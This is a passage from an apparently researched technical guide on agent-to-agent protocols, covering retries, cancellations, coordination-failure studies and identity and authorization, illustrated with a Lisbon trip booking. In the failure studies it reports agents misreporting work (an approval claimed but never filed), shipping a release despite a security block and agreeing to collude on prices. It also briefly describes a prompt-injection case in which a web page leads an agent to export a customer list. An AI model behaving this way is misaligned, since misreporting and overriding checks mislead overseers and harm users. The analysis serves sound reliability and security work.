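The assistant should show "Canceling…" until the flight agent reports a final status. If the agent replies that the task's state is "working", the assistant has to keep checking. If the reply is an error because the task has already finished, the assistant should read the task, show the user the ticket and ask whether to request a refund.

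If the reply to the cancellation gets lost, the assistant can safely send the cancellation again. But an agent that has canceled the task and deleted its record may answer the second attempt with `TaskNotFoundError`, which doesn't prove that the cancellation worked.

The flight agent can make the race less damaging by checking for a cancellation immediately before it pays and refusing cancellations from then until the airline responds. This prevents the worst result, a task marked as canceled even though the ticket is valid, but it doesn't remove the race.

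### A restart that erases the task list

The flight company updates its server software during the booking. After the server restarts, the assistant asks about `task-F1` and gets `TaskNotFoundError`. The airline may have sold the seat just before the restart, so an assistant that starts over may buy a second ticket.

This can happen with the standard software, because the default task store in A2A's Python kit keeps tasks in memory. Ghumare calls that right for a sample and wrong for anything customers use. The same failure can occur without a restart if the company runs four copies of the program, each with its own memory, and a request reaches a copy that doesn't hold the task.

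The remedy is durable storage, and the kit includes a database version of the store that a developer can switch to with a few lines of code. Webhook registrations also need a database store. Without one, the task survives a restart, but the agent loses the address where it should send notifications.

If the restart interrupts a payment, the saved record may list the task as "working" forever. When the program starts, it should look for such tasks, ask the airline what happened to each, and complete it or mark it as failed. The assistant should also set a time limit, after which it stops waiting and asks a person to look into the booking.

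### When the hotel fails after the flight is booked

Suppose every message arrives correctly and the flight agent issues the ticket, but the hotel agent then reports that Lisbon has no rooms. The user now has a flight but no hotel. If a single database held both bookings, a program could group them into one transaction, and the database would undo the first if the second failed. The airline and the hotel don't share a database, so they can't use this method.

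The assistant needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that has already taken effect. For a ticket, this is a refund. None of A2A's 11 operations provides a compensating action, so the refund is an ordinary new task, which can require more input, take days or fail.

A general "undo" operation would be hard to define, because its effect depends on the business. An airline may charge a fee for a cancellation or offer a voucher, and the fare may have risen if the user decides to rebook. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone at all.

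The assistant can reduce the risk by first making the booking that is cheaper to cancel. Suppose each booking fails 5% of the time, refunding the flight costs $150, and canceling the hotel is free. Buying the flight first costs the user an average of $7.50 per trip in refund fees (5% of $150), while booking the hotel first costs nothing. The hotel booking depends on the flight's arrival date, but the assistant can get that date from a fare search before anyone pays. So it can choose a flight, book a refundable room from May 15, and then buy the ticket. The fare may still rise in the meantime. If both companies offer temporary holds, the assistant can hold both and confirm them together, although a confirmation can still fail.

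The assistant should also save each step of this plan before taking it. Otherwise a crash after the ticket purchase leaves nobody responsible for requesting the refund. The refund request needs the same protection from duplicates as the purchase.

### Replay and retry in the Agent Client Protocol

The Agent Client Protocol for code editors is adopting stricter rules for some of these cases in version 2. That version moved from draft to preview on November 20, 2026 (Agent Client Protocol, *ACP v2 is available in Preview*), so the details may still change.

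In version 1, the agent replies to the editor's prompt only when it finishes its turn. In version 2, the reply confirms that the agent has inserted the user's message into the conversation, and separate updates report the agent's work. A successful reply contains an identifier for the message, and an error means the agent did not insert it.

That left the problem of lost replies unsolved. benbrandt, who wrote the proposal for the new reply, pointed out that the identifier doesn't make a retry safe, because an editor that never received the reply doesn't have the identifier. The editor can't find its message by comparing text either, since a user may type "yes" twice.

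The preview therefore adds an idempotency key, which is a random string. Under the current Agent Client Protocol rules, the editor creates the key when the user submits a prompt, stores it with the prompt and sends it with every attempt, even after a restart. An agent that recognizes the key returns the original message identifier and doesn't insert the prompt a second time. If the user deliberately sends the same text again, the editor creates a new key.

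Any agent that offers sessions must support the key. The agent must recognize a key for as long as it keeps the message, including after a restart, but it doesn't have to keep every message. Some agents handle simple commands locally without recording them, and they may forget those keys once the connection closes. If a repeat would matter and the editor can't rule one out, the editor should tell the user that the prompt may already have run. The key also covers only the prompt, so if an agent deletes files and then crashes, recognizing the key doesn't restore them.

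An editor that reconnects can ask the agent to replay its saved copy of the conversation. Under benbrandt's proposal for this feature, the agent can send the final state of each item instead of every intermediate update. Identifiers for the agent's messages and tool calls may change between connections, so the editor should rebuild its display from the replay. Merging the replay into the existing display could show the same answer twice under different identifiers.

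Even without a replay, the agent must send a snapshot of what it is doing now before it confirms that the session has resumed. If it has lost track of the work, it can report its state as "unknown", and the editor must then stop showing the earlier "running" state as current.

| | A2A 1.0 | Agent Client Protocol, version 2 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated message | the agent may recognize it | the agent must recognize its key while it keeps the message |
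| After reconnecting | the current state of one task | the current state of the session, and the kept history on request |
| Cancellation | the agent attempts it and returns the task's state | the agent must confirm when it has stopped active work |
| Undoing finished work | not defined | not defined |

The preview also specifies what happens when a user presses "Stop" and immediately types a new instruction, a race condition that A2A leaves unresolved. The cancellation covers earlier prompts that the agent has received but not inserted, while the new instruction stays valid. Before starting the new work, the agent must report that the old work has stopped.

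Its first rule would be the most valuable one for A2A to copy, since a duplicate ticket does more harm than a duplicate prompt. But an editor usually talks to one agent about one session, whereas A2A has to suit companies with very different systems, and some requests, such as a fare search, can be repeated without harm.

### Formal models and tests

Failures like these depend on the exact order of events, and a developer testing by hand will try only a few orders. Model checking tries all of them. The developer describes the system as a set of states and the events that change them, along with a rule that must always hold. A program then explores every state the events can lead to and reports any sequence that breaks the rule.

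In the double-booking example, the possible events are that the assistant sends or resends `msg-1`, the flight agent handles a copy, the network loses a reply, and the flight company's server restarts. The rule is that the airline sells at most one ticket for `msg-1`.

| What the flight agent does | A sequence that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| doesn't check message identifiers | send, handle, lose the reply, resend, handle |
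| remembers identifiers in memory | send, handle, restart, resend, handle |
| saves identifiers in a database with the booking | none |

The middle row is the instructive one, because an agent that passes an ordinary test for duplicates can still fail after a restart.

Researchers have applied this method to the published protocols, mostly to look for security flaws. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes each protocol in TLA+, a language for specifying such systems. Its models include ordinary failures such as transport errors and expiring credentials, as well as attacks like prompt injection. When the checker finds a state that breaks a rule, the steps that led to it become a test for real software.

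*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) automates more of the process with AgentThread, a tool that extracts the requirements from a protocol's text and converts them into TLA+ models. It then checks the models and, where possible, replays the failing sequences on the protocol's software kits. The study covers five protocols, including A2A, MCP and the Agent Client Protocol. Extracting requirements one by one seems well suited to exposing conflicts like the one in A2A over whether sending a message returns immediately.

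*A2ABreak* (2026) models A2A 1.0 as a state machine with six stages. It points out that an agent can pause for input and resume an unlimited number of times. A client therefore needs its own limit on the number of rounds to avoid an endless exchange.

Model checking covers only what the model's makers include, and its results are harder to interpret when a specification makes some behavior optional. If a checker found a trace in which an agent created two tickets for `msg-1`, the agent would not be violating A2A, because A2A doesn't require agents to detect repeated identifiers. The trace would show that A2A doesn't guarantee the single ticket a client might expect.

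Tests on running software have found delivery and consistency errors. A2A's Integration Testing Kit runs the project's SDKs for different programming languages against one another. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* reports that these tests led to several fixes in the Java SDK, including one for stream events that were dropped when an agent sent them in quick succession. If the dropped event marks the booking as completed, the assistant may keep waiting for a ticket that already exists. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* lists a later fix that reconciles the result of a blocking call with the stored task. Without it, the reply and a later `GetTask` could give different information about the same booking.

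Building products on a protocol can also expose problems. The Agent Client Protocol's maintainers made 17 alpha releases of the version 2 format in four months, while teams at the software companies Zed and JetBrains built it into their editors. The editor integration raised questions about prompts that the draft hadn't answered.

Before connecting the assistant to a real airline, its developers can cause the failures on purpose in a test system. They can block the reply to a booking, cancel during payment, and restart the flight agent's server halfway through a booking, then count how many tickets were issued.

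## Coordination failures: what goes wrong when the messages do arrive

Agents can fail to coordinate even on a network that never loses, repeats or delays a message. For example, a user in New York has an assistant book a Lisbon hotel through a San Francisco company's agent. The hotel agent confirms the room with "free cancellation until the end of Tuesday". At 12:30 am on Wednesday, the user decides to stay with a friend instead. The assistant answers that the deadline has passed, so the user keeps the room and pays for it. But the hotel agent uses San Francisco time, where it is still 9:30 on Tuesday evening, and would have accepted the cancellation.

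Both companies' records look fine because the task is marked completed and the confirmation is a valid artifact. The task's status may include an exact timestamp, but that shows when the booking finished, not which time zone's Tuesday the hotel agent meant.

A coordination failure occurs when agents reach a joint result that is wrong for the user, even though every message arrived and was well formed. For example, booking a 7:10 am flight for a user who can't fly before 9 am is a coordination failure, whatever the status of the tasks. If the flight agent sells a second ticket because a reply got lost, that isn't a coordination failure, since better delivery would have prevented it.

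### Catalogues of failures

Researchers study these failures by collecting traces, which are step-by-step records of what each agent wrote and did, and sorting the mistakes into types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known catalogue, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which has 14 types of failure in three groups. Six expert annotators worked on traces from seven popular frameworks, and the final dataset has more than 1,600 traces.

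| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | an agent disobeys the task's instructions, repeats a finished step or loses the conversation history | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | an agent doesn't ask for clarification, withholds information or ignores another agent's input | 37% |
| Task verification | the agents stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all | 21% |

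These shares come from an early edition with about 200 traces, as quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). They depend on which frameworks the team chose, and the traces come from models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, that are several generations old.

The systems in MAST also have a shared workspace, and all their agents work for one party. On the Lisbon trip, the flight and hotel companies keep their data to themselves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation. Each agent ran in its own sealed container, with documents, tools and credentials the others couldn't see, and could reach the others only through a message service with a directory. The researchers ran 488 scenarios in areas such as legal drafting, purchasing and contract negotiation, for a total of more than 2,500 runs. The models were Claude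 Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6, all much newer than MAST's, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

The resulting catalogue has 20 types of failure, seven of which have no counterpart in MAST. Several would be easy to reproduce on the Lisbon trip.

Whether a lead agent contacted its colleagues depended mostly on the wording of the task. The lead usually asked for colleagues' documents if the assignment named them, but otherwise it often worked alone, even though the directory listed the colleagues. In one antitrust case, the lead contacted none of its three colleagues and listed an expert's report as "not provided", although one of them had it. The finished memo still scored 0.75 out of 1, so the failure wasn't apparent from the score.

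An agent can also be wrong about its own abilities. In one task, a team had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, and only one agent could reach the web. When the system blocked that agent's built-in browsing tool, the agent reported that it had no web access, and the team scored zero. In another run, the agent with web access used a command-line program and reported that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0.

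The failure most like the flight and hotel problem occurred in a customer-records task. A coordinator asked a legal specialist about a discount and received the approved terms, but never passed them to the agent that had to record them. An assistant that received the flight's arrival date and didn't send it to the hotel agent would make the same mistake.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents noticed contradictions but often did nothing useful about them. In a simulated break-in, an analyst's records showed that one machine was compromised, but the lead had isolated a different one. The analyst objected, then filed a report that described the right machine in its text but listed the wrong one in the field for the isolated machine.

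AI tools did much of the sorting, and people checked the most consequential cases. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore make claims about which failures occur, not how often. The scenarios also require agents to depend on one another and often withhold information from them, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer failures.

Other catalogues cover failures that MAST barely touches. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* lists one catalogue of 63 incidents from systems in use, including runaway loops and exhausted budgets, and another about agents that share a database and read outdated entries. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds cases from forecasting. In one, agents criticized each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared, which can happen even when every message is polite, relevant and valid.

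### The same work over different protocols

If protocols caused many of these failures, changing only the protocol should change the results. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su et al., 2025) tested this by keeping the model, prompts and workflow fixed and switching only the protocol software, between A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora. In one test, a small team answered questions about documents. In another, four workers processed 1,000 queries. A third test shut down three of eight agents every two minutes, let them rejoin, and compared how often the group found answers before the crash and after it had recovered.

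| Protocol | Document tasks solved, on average | Mean response time, 1,000 queries | Answer rate after recovery from a crash, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 9.70 s | 98.9% |
| IBM's ACP | 5.25 | 9.66 s | 92.4% |
| ANP | 7.28 | 11.36 s | 87.0% |
| Agora | 6.27 | 13.14 s | 81.3% |

Only the document column bears on coordination, and it is the hardest to interpret. Du and colleagues attribute A2A's lead to its light messages and its Agent Cards, which make it easy to match roles to agents. Light messages explain why a team is faster, but not why it gets more answers right. The paper gives confidence intervals for response times but only averages for the document tasks, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

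The response times are more reliable, but packaging messages doesn't explain the 3.5-second gap, since Agora's software needed only about 4 milliseconds per message with four workers. Du and colleagues attribute the delay to setting up sessions and negotiating each request. The crash test measures delivery, specifically whether agents can reach one another again after a restart. Even before the crashes, the agents found answers to only about 15% of the questions.

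All the main experiments used one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is now old. In preliminary runs of the speed test with other models, the differences between protocols were similar. In a similar test with newer models, Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced A2A's message formats with a plain relay and found no systematic effect on results. Message length and the number of agents mattered more. The two findings are compatible if a protocol affects speed and recovery but has little influence on whether agents use what they receive.

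*The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the newer protocol NLIP had 8.4 to 9.6 times lower latency than A2A's software kit on two laptops, and about four times lower on a faster one. The measurement covers creating messages, connecting and sending, but not running the language models. When a model takes several seconds to answer, a user would hardly notice the difference.

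Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, compared how much work each protocol leaves to the developer. They used each protocol to build the same group of agents, which turns a written description into a software design. One agent drafts the design, a second checks its syntax with a parser, a third checks its meaning against the description, and a coordinator returns any errors for another attempt. The MCP version was simpler, but the developers had to write their own code to track conversations and jobs. A2A supplied that tracking but required a more complicated program. In both versions, the checks that catch a wrong design are part of the workflow, since neither protocol provides them.

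### One agent against several

Some coordination failures disappear if one agent does all the work. Cemri and colleagues began by observing that several agents often do barely better than one on popular benchmarks. In the web research test described earlier, a single agent did better on recent facts than one that delegated.

Using a single agent also causes problems, because everything it reads piles up in its context window. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) measured this over 450 runs. For simple queries, a single agent with MCP tools was faster. For complex queries involving several projects, a group of agents connected by A2A used 3.1 times fewer tokens and cost 39% less. The saving seems to come from dividing the work among several context windows, although the study presents it as a choice between MCP and A2A. Predoaia and colleagues'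 system shows that several agents can also cooperate over MCP.

Using several agents is clearly worthwhile when each can do something the others can't. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' business software task, teams scored 0.95 when one member had permission to make changes and 0.12 when nobody did. Adding agents without adding abilities may not help. In 180 runs of a contract negotiation, four-agent teams scored lower than two-agent teams, regardless of which model played the buyer and which played the seller.

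The assistant therefore needs the flight company's agent, which can sell tickets. Splitting the assistant into a planner, a writer and a reviewer creates more points where the arrival date can get lost, so its developers should test whether the split is worthwhile.

### When facts arrive one at a time

Even with one user and one model, the model performs worse when the user reveals the request gradually. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving math problems, in more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average than when models got the whole instruction at once.

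Models did almost as well when they received all the pieces together as a list, so the splitting itself didn't cause the loss. The models tended to attempt an answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep those assumptions when later facts contradicted them. Most of the decline came from unreliability, as the same model could do very well on a task in one conversation and badly on it in the next.

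In A2A exchanges, the details of a request often arrive over several messages. The flight agent gets a request, pauses to ask for the number of bags, pauses again for the passport name, and later learns that the user wants a different return date. If its model has already chosen a fare without a checked bag, it may keep that fare even after the bag count arrives. In Laban and colleagues' tests, restating everything in a final message recovered part of the lost performance, so the assistant could send the full, current request each time instead of only the new fact.

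The strongest models in that study, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from early 2025. Tang and colleagues' planning test, described earlier, suggests newer models still struggle when they have to gather facts by asking.

### Would a better protocol prevent these failures?

The case for a better protocol has four premises:

1. Failures happen because a message lacks some information or because nobody records some state.
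2. Designers can foresee what will be missing and define a field for it.
3. Agents fill in that field correctly.
4. Ordinary code acts on what the field contains.

The table applies them to failures from the catalogues, translated to the trip.

| Failure | On the trip | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing while a request is still open | the assistant announces the trip is booked while the hotel agent waits for an answer | protocol: code checks for unfinished tasks |
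| Records that disagree | the flight company has a return on the 19th, the assistant has the 18th | protocol: both sides compare fields before confirming |
| A limit that changes on the way | "at most $600" becomes "about $600" | protocol: a required field that every agent copies unchanged |
| A word with two meanings | "the end of Tuesday" | a shared definition |
| A term with different rules behind it | "refundable" means cash to one company and a voucher to the other | a shared definition |
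| A result that goes no further | the assistant reads the arrival date and doesn't forward it | the model |
| A contradiction without consequences | the assistant sees that the flight lands on the 15th and books the 14th anyway | the model, or code that compares the dates |

Missing information explains only a minority of these failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest where a fix would help most for each of their 20 failures, and they name the protocol for about six. It is their only suggestion for two of these, records that disagree and actions that nobody can trace back to the instruction that led to them. Cemri and colleagues also consider protocols such as MCP and A2A insufficient for many of the failures in MAST. Their agents misunderstood one another even within a single framework, where they shared a message format.

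Designers can foresee some of the details that messages would otherwise omit, such as the time zone of a deadline, and add fields for them. But no travel standard will have a field for "a room where I won't hear the elevator".

Requiring a field in a message also doesn't make an agent truthful. In one negotiation, a specialist reported that it had filed an approval, but its lead found no record of it. If the protocol had required a field called `approved`, the specialist could have entered "true" just as easily.

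In a software release scenario, the security agent decided to block the release, but the release agent shipped it anyway because nothing connected the two decisions. In another scenario, the procedure required comparing two copies of a trained model numerically. The first version failed, and the release went ahead only after later rounds found no difference. A required field is therefore useful mainly when code enforces it. The hotel's deadline would have caused no trouble if the protocol had required a time zone and the assistant's software had rejected any deadline without one.

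### Agreeing on what words mean

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides communication between agents into three layers. The communication layer delivers the message, the syntactic layer gives it a form both sides can parse, and the semantic layer makes sure both understand it the same way. The paper's example is "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts, but software can deliver and parse the sentence correctly and still book a flight to the wrong city.

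Of 18 protocols rated on nine features, 13 fully define how messages travel, but only three, A2A, Agora and PXP, explicitly support clarification. The ratings are based on specifications rather than tests, and some are debatable. MCP gets no credit for clarification, although its servers can ask users for missing details. A2A gets full credit because an agent can pause a task to ask for input, but an agent that assumes "Springfield" means the city in Illinois won't ask which one the user meant.

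Older protocols such as KQML and the FIPA language tried to fix the meaning of a message such as "tell" in advance by defining it through the sender's beliefs and intentions. Predoaia and colleagues recount critics' objection that nobody can inspect the beliefs of another company's agent. Later researchers instead defined messages by the public commitments they create. If the flight agent's "confirmed" commits it to a seat on a certain flight, the assistant can look up the booking to check. The graph-based protocol of Ben Khaled and Monticolo works this way. An agent that reports data commits itself to that data being in the shared graph, and the receiver can rerun the query.

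Agora has the most direct method of the current protocols. Its agents write what they have negotiated into a protocol document that defines each field, its units and the conditions for success. Later messages refer to the document by a hash, a short code computed from its text, so both sides can confirm that they are using the same version. ANP instead links the terms in its messages to public vocabularies on the web, which helps with common concepts such as "product" but not with one hotel's cancellation policy.

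Two travel companies could agree in writing that "refundable" means a full refund to the original card, but someone has to notice the ambiguity first. For a single trip, it is usually easier for an agent to restate anything ambiguous so that it has only one reading. The hotel agent could write "until 11:59 pm on Tuesday, San Francisco time", or the assistant could ask for the exact deadline and time zone before telling the user.

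### Do stronger models make the problem fade?

The opposing view is that these failures don't call for better protocols, because a capable model will include the time zone and ask about Springfield without a rule. *GenCoord* (2026) has the best evidence for this. Two agents with private information had to agree on who would do what and then do it. In one version, they used a short formal language in which a commitment had a fixed form. In the other, they talked freely and submitted only the final agreement in a structured form. Both versions used the same DeepSeek model on 128 groups of tasks, with the roles swapped and three repetitions.

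The agents succeeded in all 768 trials with the formal language and in 766 of 768 with free conversation. In one failure, the agents never reached an agreement. In the other, they agreed on work that didn't fit the task and kept to the agreement. The second is a clear coordination failure that the formal language might have prevented, but one case in 768 is weak grounds for adopting a new protocol.

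Some failures depend on which model the agents run. In a simulated car market that invited buyers to collude, the two Claude models refused, while agents running GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 agreed to hold back their offers. A different message format would not have changed this. Stronger models also did better in Tang and colleagues' tests.

Cemri and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that better models won't be enough. Shekkizhar and colleagues' results support them so far, since strong models still left other agents uncontacted and accepted claims without checking. These results probably differ from *GenCoord*'s because the tasks were different. *GenCoord*'s agents knew that they had to reach an agreement, whereas the legal agents often had to realize for themselves that something was missing. The Tuesday deadline is like the legal tasks, because an agent that has only one city in mind would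 see no sign of a problem in the sentence.

A stronger model would detect such gaps more often, but it still couldn't supply facts that only the other company has. It would also have no reason to request clarification when its own interpretation seems complete. Simple checks in ordinary code will therefore probably stay worthwhile, whichever model writes the messages.

### Finding the step that went wrong

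When the user complains about the hotel bill, the assistant's developers have to find the cause afterwards. For that, they need a trace with an entry for each step: the time, the program, the full message, and the context and task identifiers. The search then runs backwards:

1. Start with the wrong result, which is the charge for the room, and find the hotel task that produced it.
2. List every message with that task identifier, and every later message in the same context.
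3. Find what the assistant told the user about the task, and when.
4. Compare each step with the one before it, and stop where the meaning changed.

The search ends where the assistant converted the hotel agent's "the end of Tuesday" to midnight in New York. A developer who saw only the tasks' final states would have found that both companies reported success.

The flight and hotel companies use the same task identifiers in their own logs, so two companies can match up their records if they are willing to share them. This is harder with a chain of several companies, because each identifier covers only one link. Shekkizhar and colleagues had every agent's logs, and needed them because an agent that honestly believes a document is missing looks the same from the outside as one that is lying about it. Even with all the logs, a gap in the record can make a true statement look invented, so the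 team checked flagged statements by hand.

Many developers would like a language model to read the trace of a failed run and identify the cause. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found two obstacles. Failed runs often finish without an error signal to show where to look, and when several models judged the same failures from the same final answers, they disagreed about the causes.

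*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of such judgments. People first read failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automatic method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. The models tested, including OpenAI's o1, are now old, and newer ones may do considerably better. Until developers have tested newer models on their own traces, they should treat a model's answer as a suggestion about where to start reading.

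Responsibility is hard to assign partly because some failures have more than one responsible step. The hotel agent could have prevented the lost refund by including a time zone in the deadline. The assistant could also have prevented it, either by asking for the time zone or by sending the cancellation and letting the hotel agent decide. A natural rule is to blame the earliest step whose correction would have given the right result, which here is the hotel agent's message. But two careful readers could still name different companies, because both steps were worth fixing.

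## Identity and authority: on whose behalf an agent acts

A complete trace of the hotel dispute would show which program sent each message, but not necessarily which person the program was acting for or what that person had allowed. A remote agent needs to settle these points before it acts. Suppose the flight agent receives the message "Change the return on booking QX7R2M to May 19." It faces four questions:

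| Question | A possible answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is calling? | the assistant, using its maker's account | whether any user asked for the change |
| Which person does it serve? | the traveler named on the booking | whether the traveler wants the change |
| What has that person allowed? | one change of date, for at most $140 | whether the program will keep to that |
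| Who is accountable for the result? | the traveler, the assistant's maker or the flight company | how much each of them has to pay |

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization establishes what the caller may do. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether a service should allow it. A service can also confirm that a request is authorized without learning who authorized it. For example, an airline could accept a prepaid voucher from an assistant without identifying the buyer, although it would still need a passenger's name for the ticket.

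The first question has more than one answer because "the assistant" can mean the product that thousands of people use or the running copy that serves this user. That copy may also start a subagent to handle the flight.

Accountability depends on records as well as on contracts and law. If the assistant spends more than the user's budget, someone has to work out what the user allowed and which program exceeded it, which is hard when the program has logged in as the user. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency, describes people giving agents their own passwords as a common pattern. The airline's log then shows only that the traveler changed the ticket. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, gives a worse case, in which a web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list and the log shows that an employee exported it at 2 am.

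### What A2A does about identity

A2A relies on ordinary web security to establish identity. The assistant reads the flight agent's card to see which login schemes it accepts, obtains credentials separately and sends them with every request, normally in a header outside the message. The flight agent must check the credentials each time and reject the request if they are missing or invalid. It then applies its own rules about what to allow, which may depend on the skill, the action, the data or the permissions attached to the login.

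A2A has no standard field for the user making the request, so Eon put the user's identity in the context identifier. In some cases, the login can identify the user instead. If the traveler has an account with the flight company and signs in there, the assistant can receive a credential that identifies the traveler. But if the assistant's maker uses one company account for all its customers, the credential identifies only the maker.

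The protocol also leaves the requested action vague, because a request doesn't name a skill. A program that checks permissions at this boundary therefore has nothing definite to check, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. It has to wait until the flight agent calls a tool, whose name ordinary code can compare with a list. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow the client's existing permissions, because otherwise a client could gain a permission by claiming it.

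### The pause for permission

Suppose the new return flight costs $140 more, and the flight company requires the cardholder's approval for any charge. Version 1.0 of A2A handles this as follows:

1. The flight agent creates a task for the change, because only a task can pause.
2. It sets the task's state to "auth required" and explains in the status message what it needs: "Charging $140 to the card on file requires the cardholder's approval."
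3. The assistant shows the user the request. It can also send a message to the paused task to correct or refuse the request, perhaps because the user will pay at most $100.
4. The user approves on the flight company's own secure page. The approval goes straight to the company, so the assistant never handles it.
5. The flight agent may continue at once, without another message from the assistant. The assistant therefore has to keep a stream open, poll or use a webhook, or it may miss the result.

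A request for approval can travel up a chain of agents, as when the airline's agent asks through a travel platform. The user's approval should still go directly to the airline, because every company along the chain could read it if it were sent back in the messages. When companies do agree to send credentials through the chain, the A2A Protocol specification recommends encrypting them and making them usable only by the agent that asked.

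A2A's earlier documentation, from 2025, had the client fetch the credentials separately and send them in its next message. MuleSoft documents a login policy of this older kind, which looks for an access token inside the message and returns "auth required" if there is none. The weakness of this approach is that the token can end up in a task's history or a model's context window along with the message.

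### Why the pause grants nothing

The flight agent sets the status itself, so "auth required" shows only that the agent has asked for permission. If that status counted as permission, or if a return to "working" proved that somebody had approved, the agent could authorize its own charges.

AGNTCY quotes a rule from the specification's working draft, which is newer than the 1.0.0 release, that an agent must not treat the change of state as authorization for any operation. The draft also leaves the approval's scope, duration and withdrawal to the agent's own software, to whoever issued the credential, or to an extension. Two flight companies could therefore both follow A2A while one treats an approval as covering a single charge and the other the whole trip.

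Under the draft, an agent also can't assume that an approval covers later messages on the same task. Suppose the user approves the $140 and then, before the change is complete, writes "add a bag" in a message with the same task identifier. The bag costs $60. The user approved a price for a date change, so the flight agent has to ask again unless the approval expressly covered extras. Without this rule, a company could use approval for a small charge to make a much larger one.

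This caution leads to more interruptions. NIST compares the effect to an attack on phone logins in which criminals send approval requests until the victim taps "allow" to make them stop. A user who has approved a date change, a bag and a seat may approve the fourth request without reading it. One solution is for the user to approve a bounded plan once, such as "up to $250 in changes to this ticket before Friday". The flight agent then asks again only if it needs to exceed that limit.

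### The confused deputy

The flight agent's own airline login lets it change any ticket the flight company sold. Suppose another customer's assistant sends the message "Change the return on booking QX7R2M to May 19," either by mistake or because somebody found the reference on a discarded boarding pass. The flight agent identifies the calling program and forwards the change. The airline receives a valid request from a trusted partner and changes a stranger's flight.

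Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a trusted program that someone gets to use its own rights for a person who doesn't have them. Nobody hacked the flight agent, and every login was genuine. The mistake was checking whether the flight agent was allowed to change the booking instead of whether the person asking was.

Language models make the mistake easier, because the model chooses which tool to call based on a request written in prose. The check therefore belongs in ordinary code, which can compare the caller's verified identity with the booking's owner before the tool runs. It can't do this if the request identifies only the assistant's maker.

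### Access to tasks

A task identifier, like a booking reference, can be seen by people who shouldn't have access to what it identifies. Identifiers appear in logs, support tickets, error reports and a model's context. If knowing `task-F2` were enough to open the task, anyone who saw it there could read the itinerary or cancel the change. Making identifiers long and random stops outsiders from guessing them but doesn't protect tasks whose identifiers have leaked.

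A2A requires the remote agent to check the caller's rights on every operation, including reading, listing, canceling and subscribing to a task. MCP's Tasks extension had no such rule when it came out in July 2026. According to Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), the proposal behind the extension had four security points. The published text repeats three of them word for word and omits one, which required servers to check, on every request about a task, that the client has permission to access it.

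A server can therefore follow the published extension exactly and still let anyone with a task's identifier read its result, answer its questions or cancel it. Mindgard, a security company, thinks the omission was an accident and reported it to the maintainers. Tying tasks to users is sometimes difficult, because MCP no longer has sessions and some servers have no login. But a server whose users log in can check that a task belongs to the user making the request.

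A2A's rule has a gap too, because each agent defines its own boundaries. If the assistant's maker uses one account for all its users, the flight agent correctly lets that account read all of those users' tasks. A user could then type somebody else's task identifier into the chat and ask for the status. The assistant would get it from the flight agent, and this time the assistant would be the confused deputy. To prevent this, the assistant's own code has to check that each task belongs to the user asking about it.

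An agent also shouldn't reveal that a task exists to someone who isn't allowed to see it. If a server returns "forbidden" for another customer's task and "not found" for an invented one, somebody with a list of identifiers from an old log could find out which are real. With a clinic's booking agent, that alone could expose a patient. Mindgard recommends returning the same error in both cases and limiting failed attempts. The A2A specification forbids revealing such tasks, yet it lists an attempt to open another user's task as an example of a "forbidden" error. An agent can satisfy both passages only if it returns "forbidden" for invented identifiers too. Response times can also reveal whether a task exists, so the agent must check permissions before it runs any database query that could expose this.

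### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

OAuth, the system that lets an app read somebody's calendar without their password, uses access tokens, which are strings that a service accepts as evidence of permission. An extension called token exchange, a standard since January 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. It could work like this on the trip:

1. The user signs in and allows the assistant to arrange travel, which gives the assistant a token for that user.
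2. The assistant sends this token to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and asks for one that works only at the flight company.
3. The server checks that this assistant may act for this user. As Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* explains, the user's token can include a list of permitted agents in a field called `may_act`.
4. The server issues a token that names the user in one field, `sub`, and the assistant in another, `act`, and that expires after, say, ten minutes.
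5. The flight agent exchanges this token for one that works at the airline. The user stays in `sub`, the flight agent moves into `act`, and the assistant appears nested inside it.

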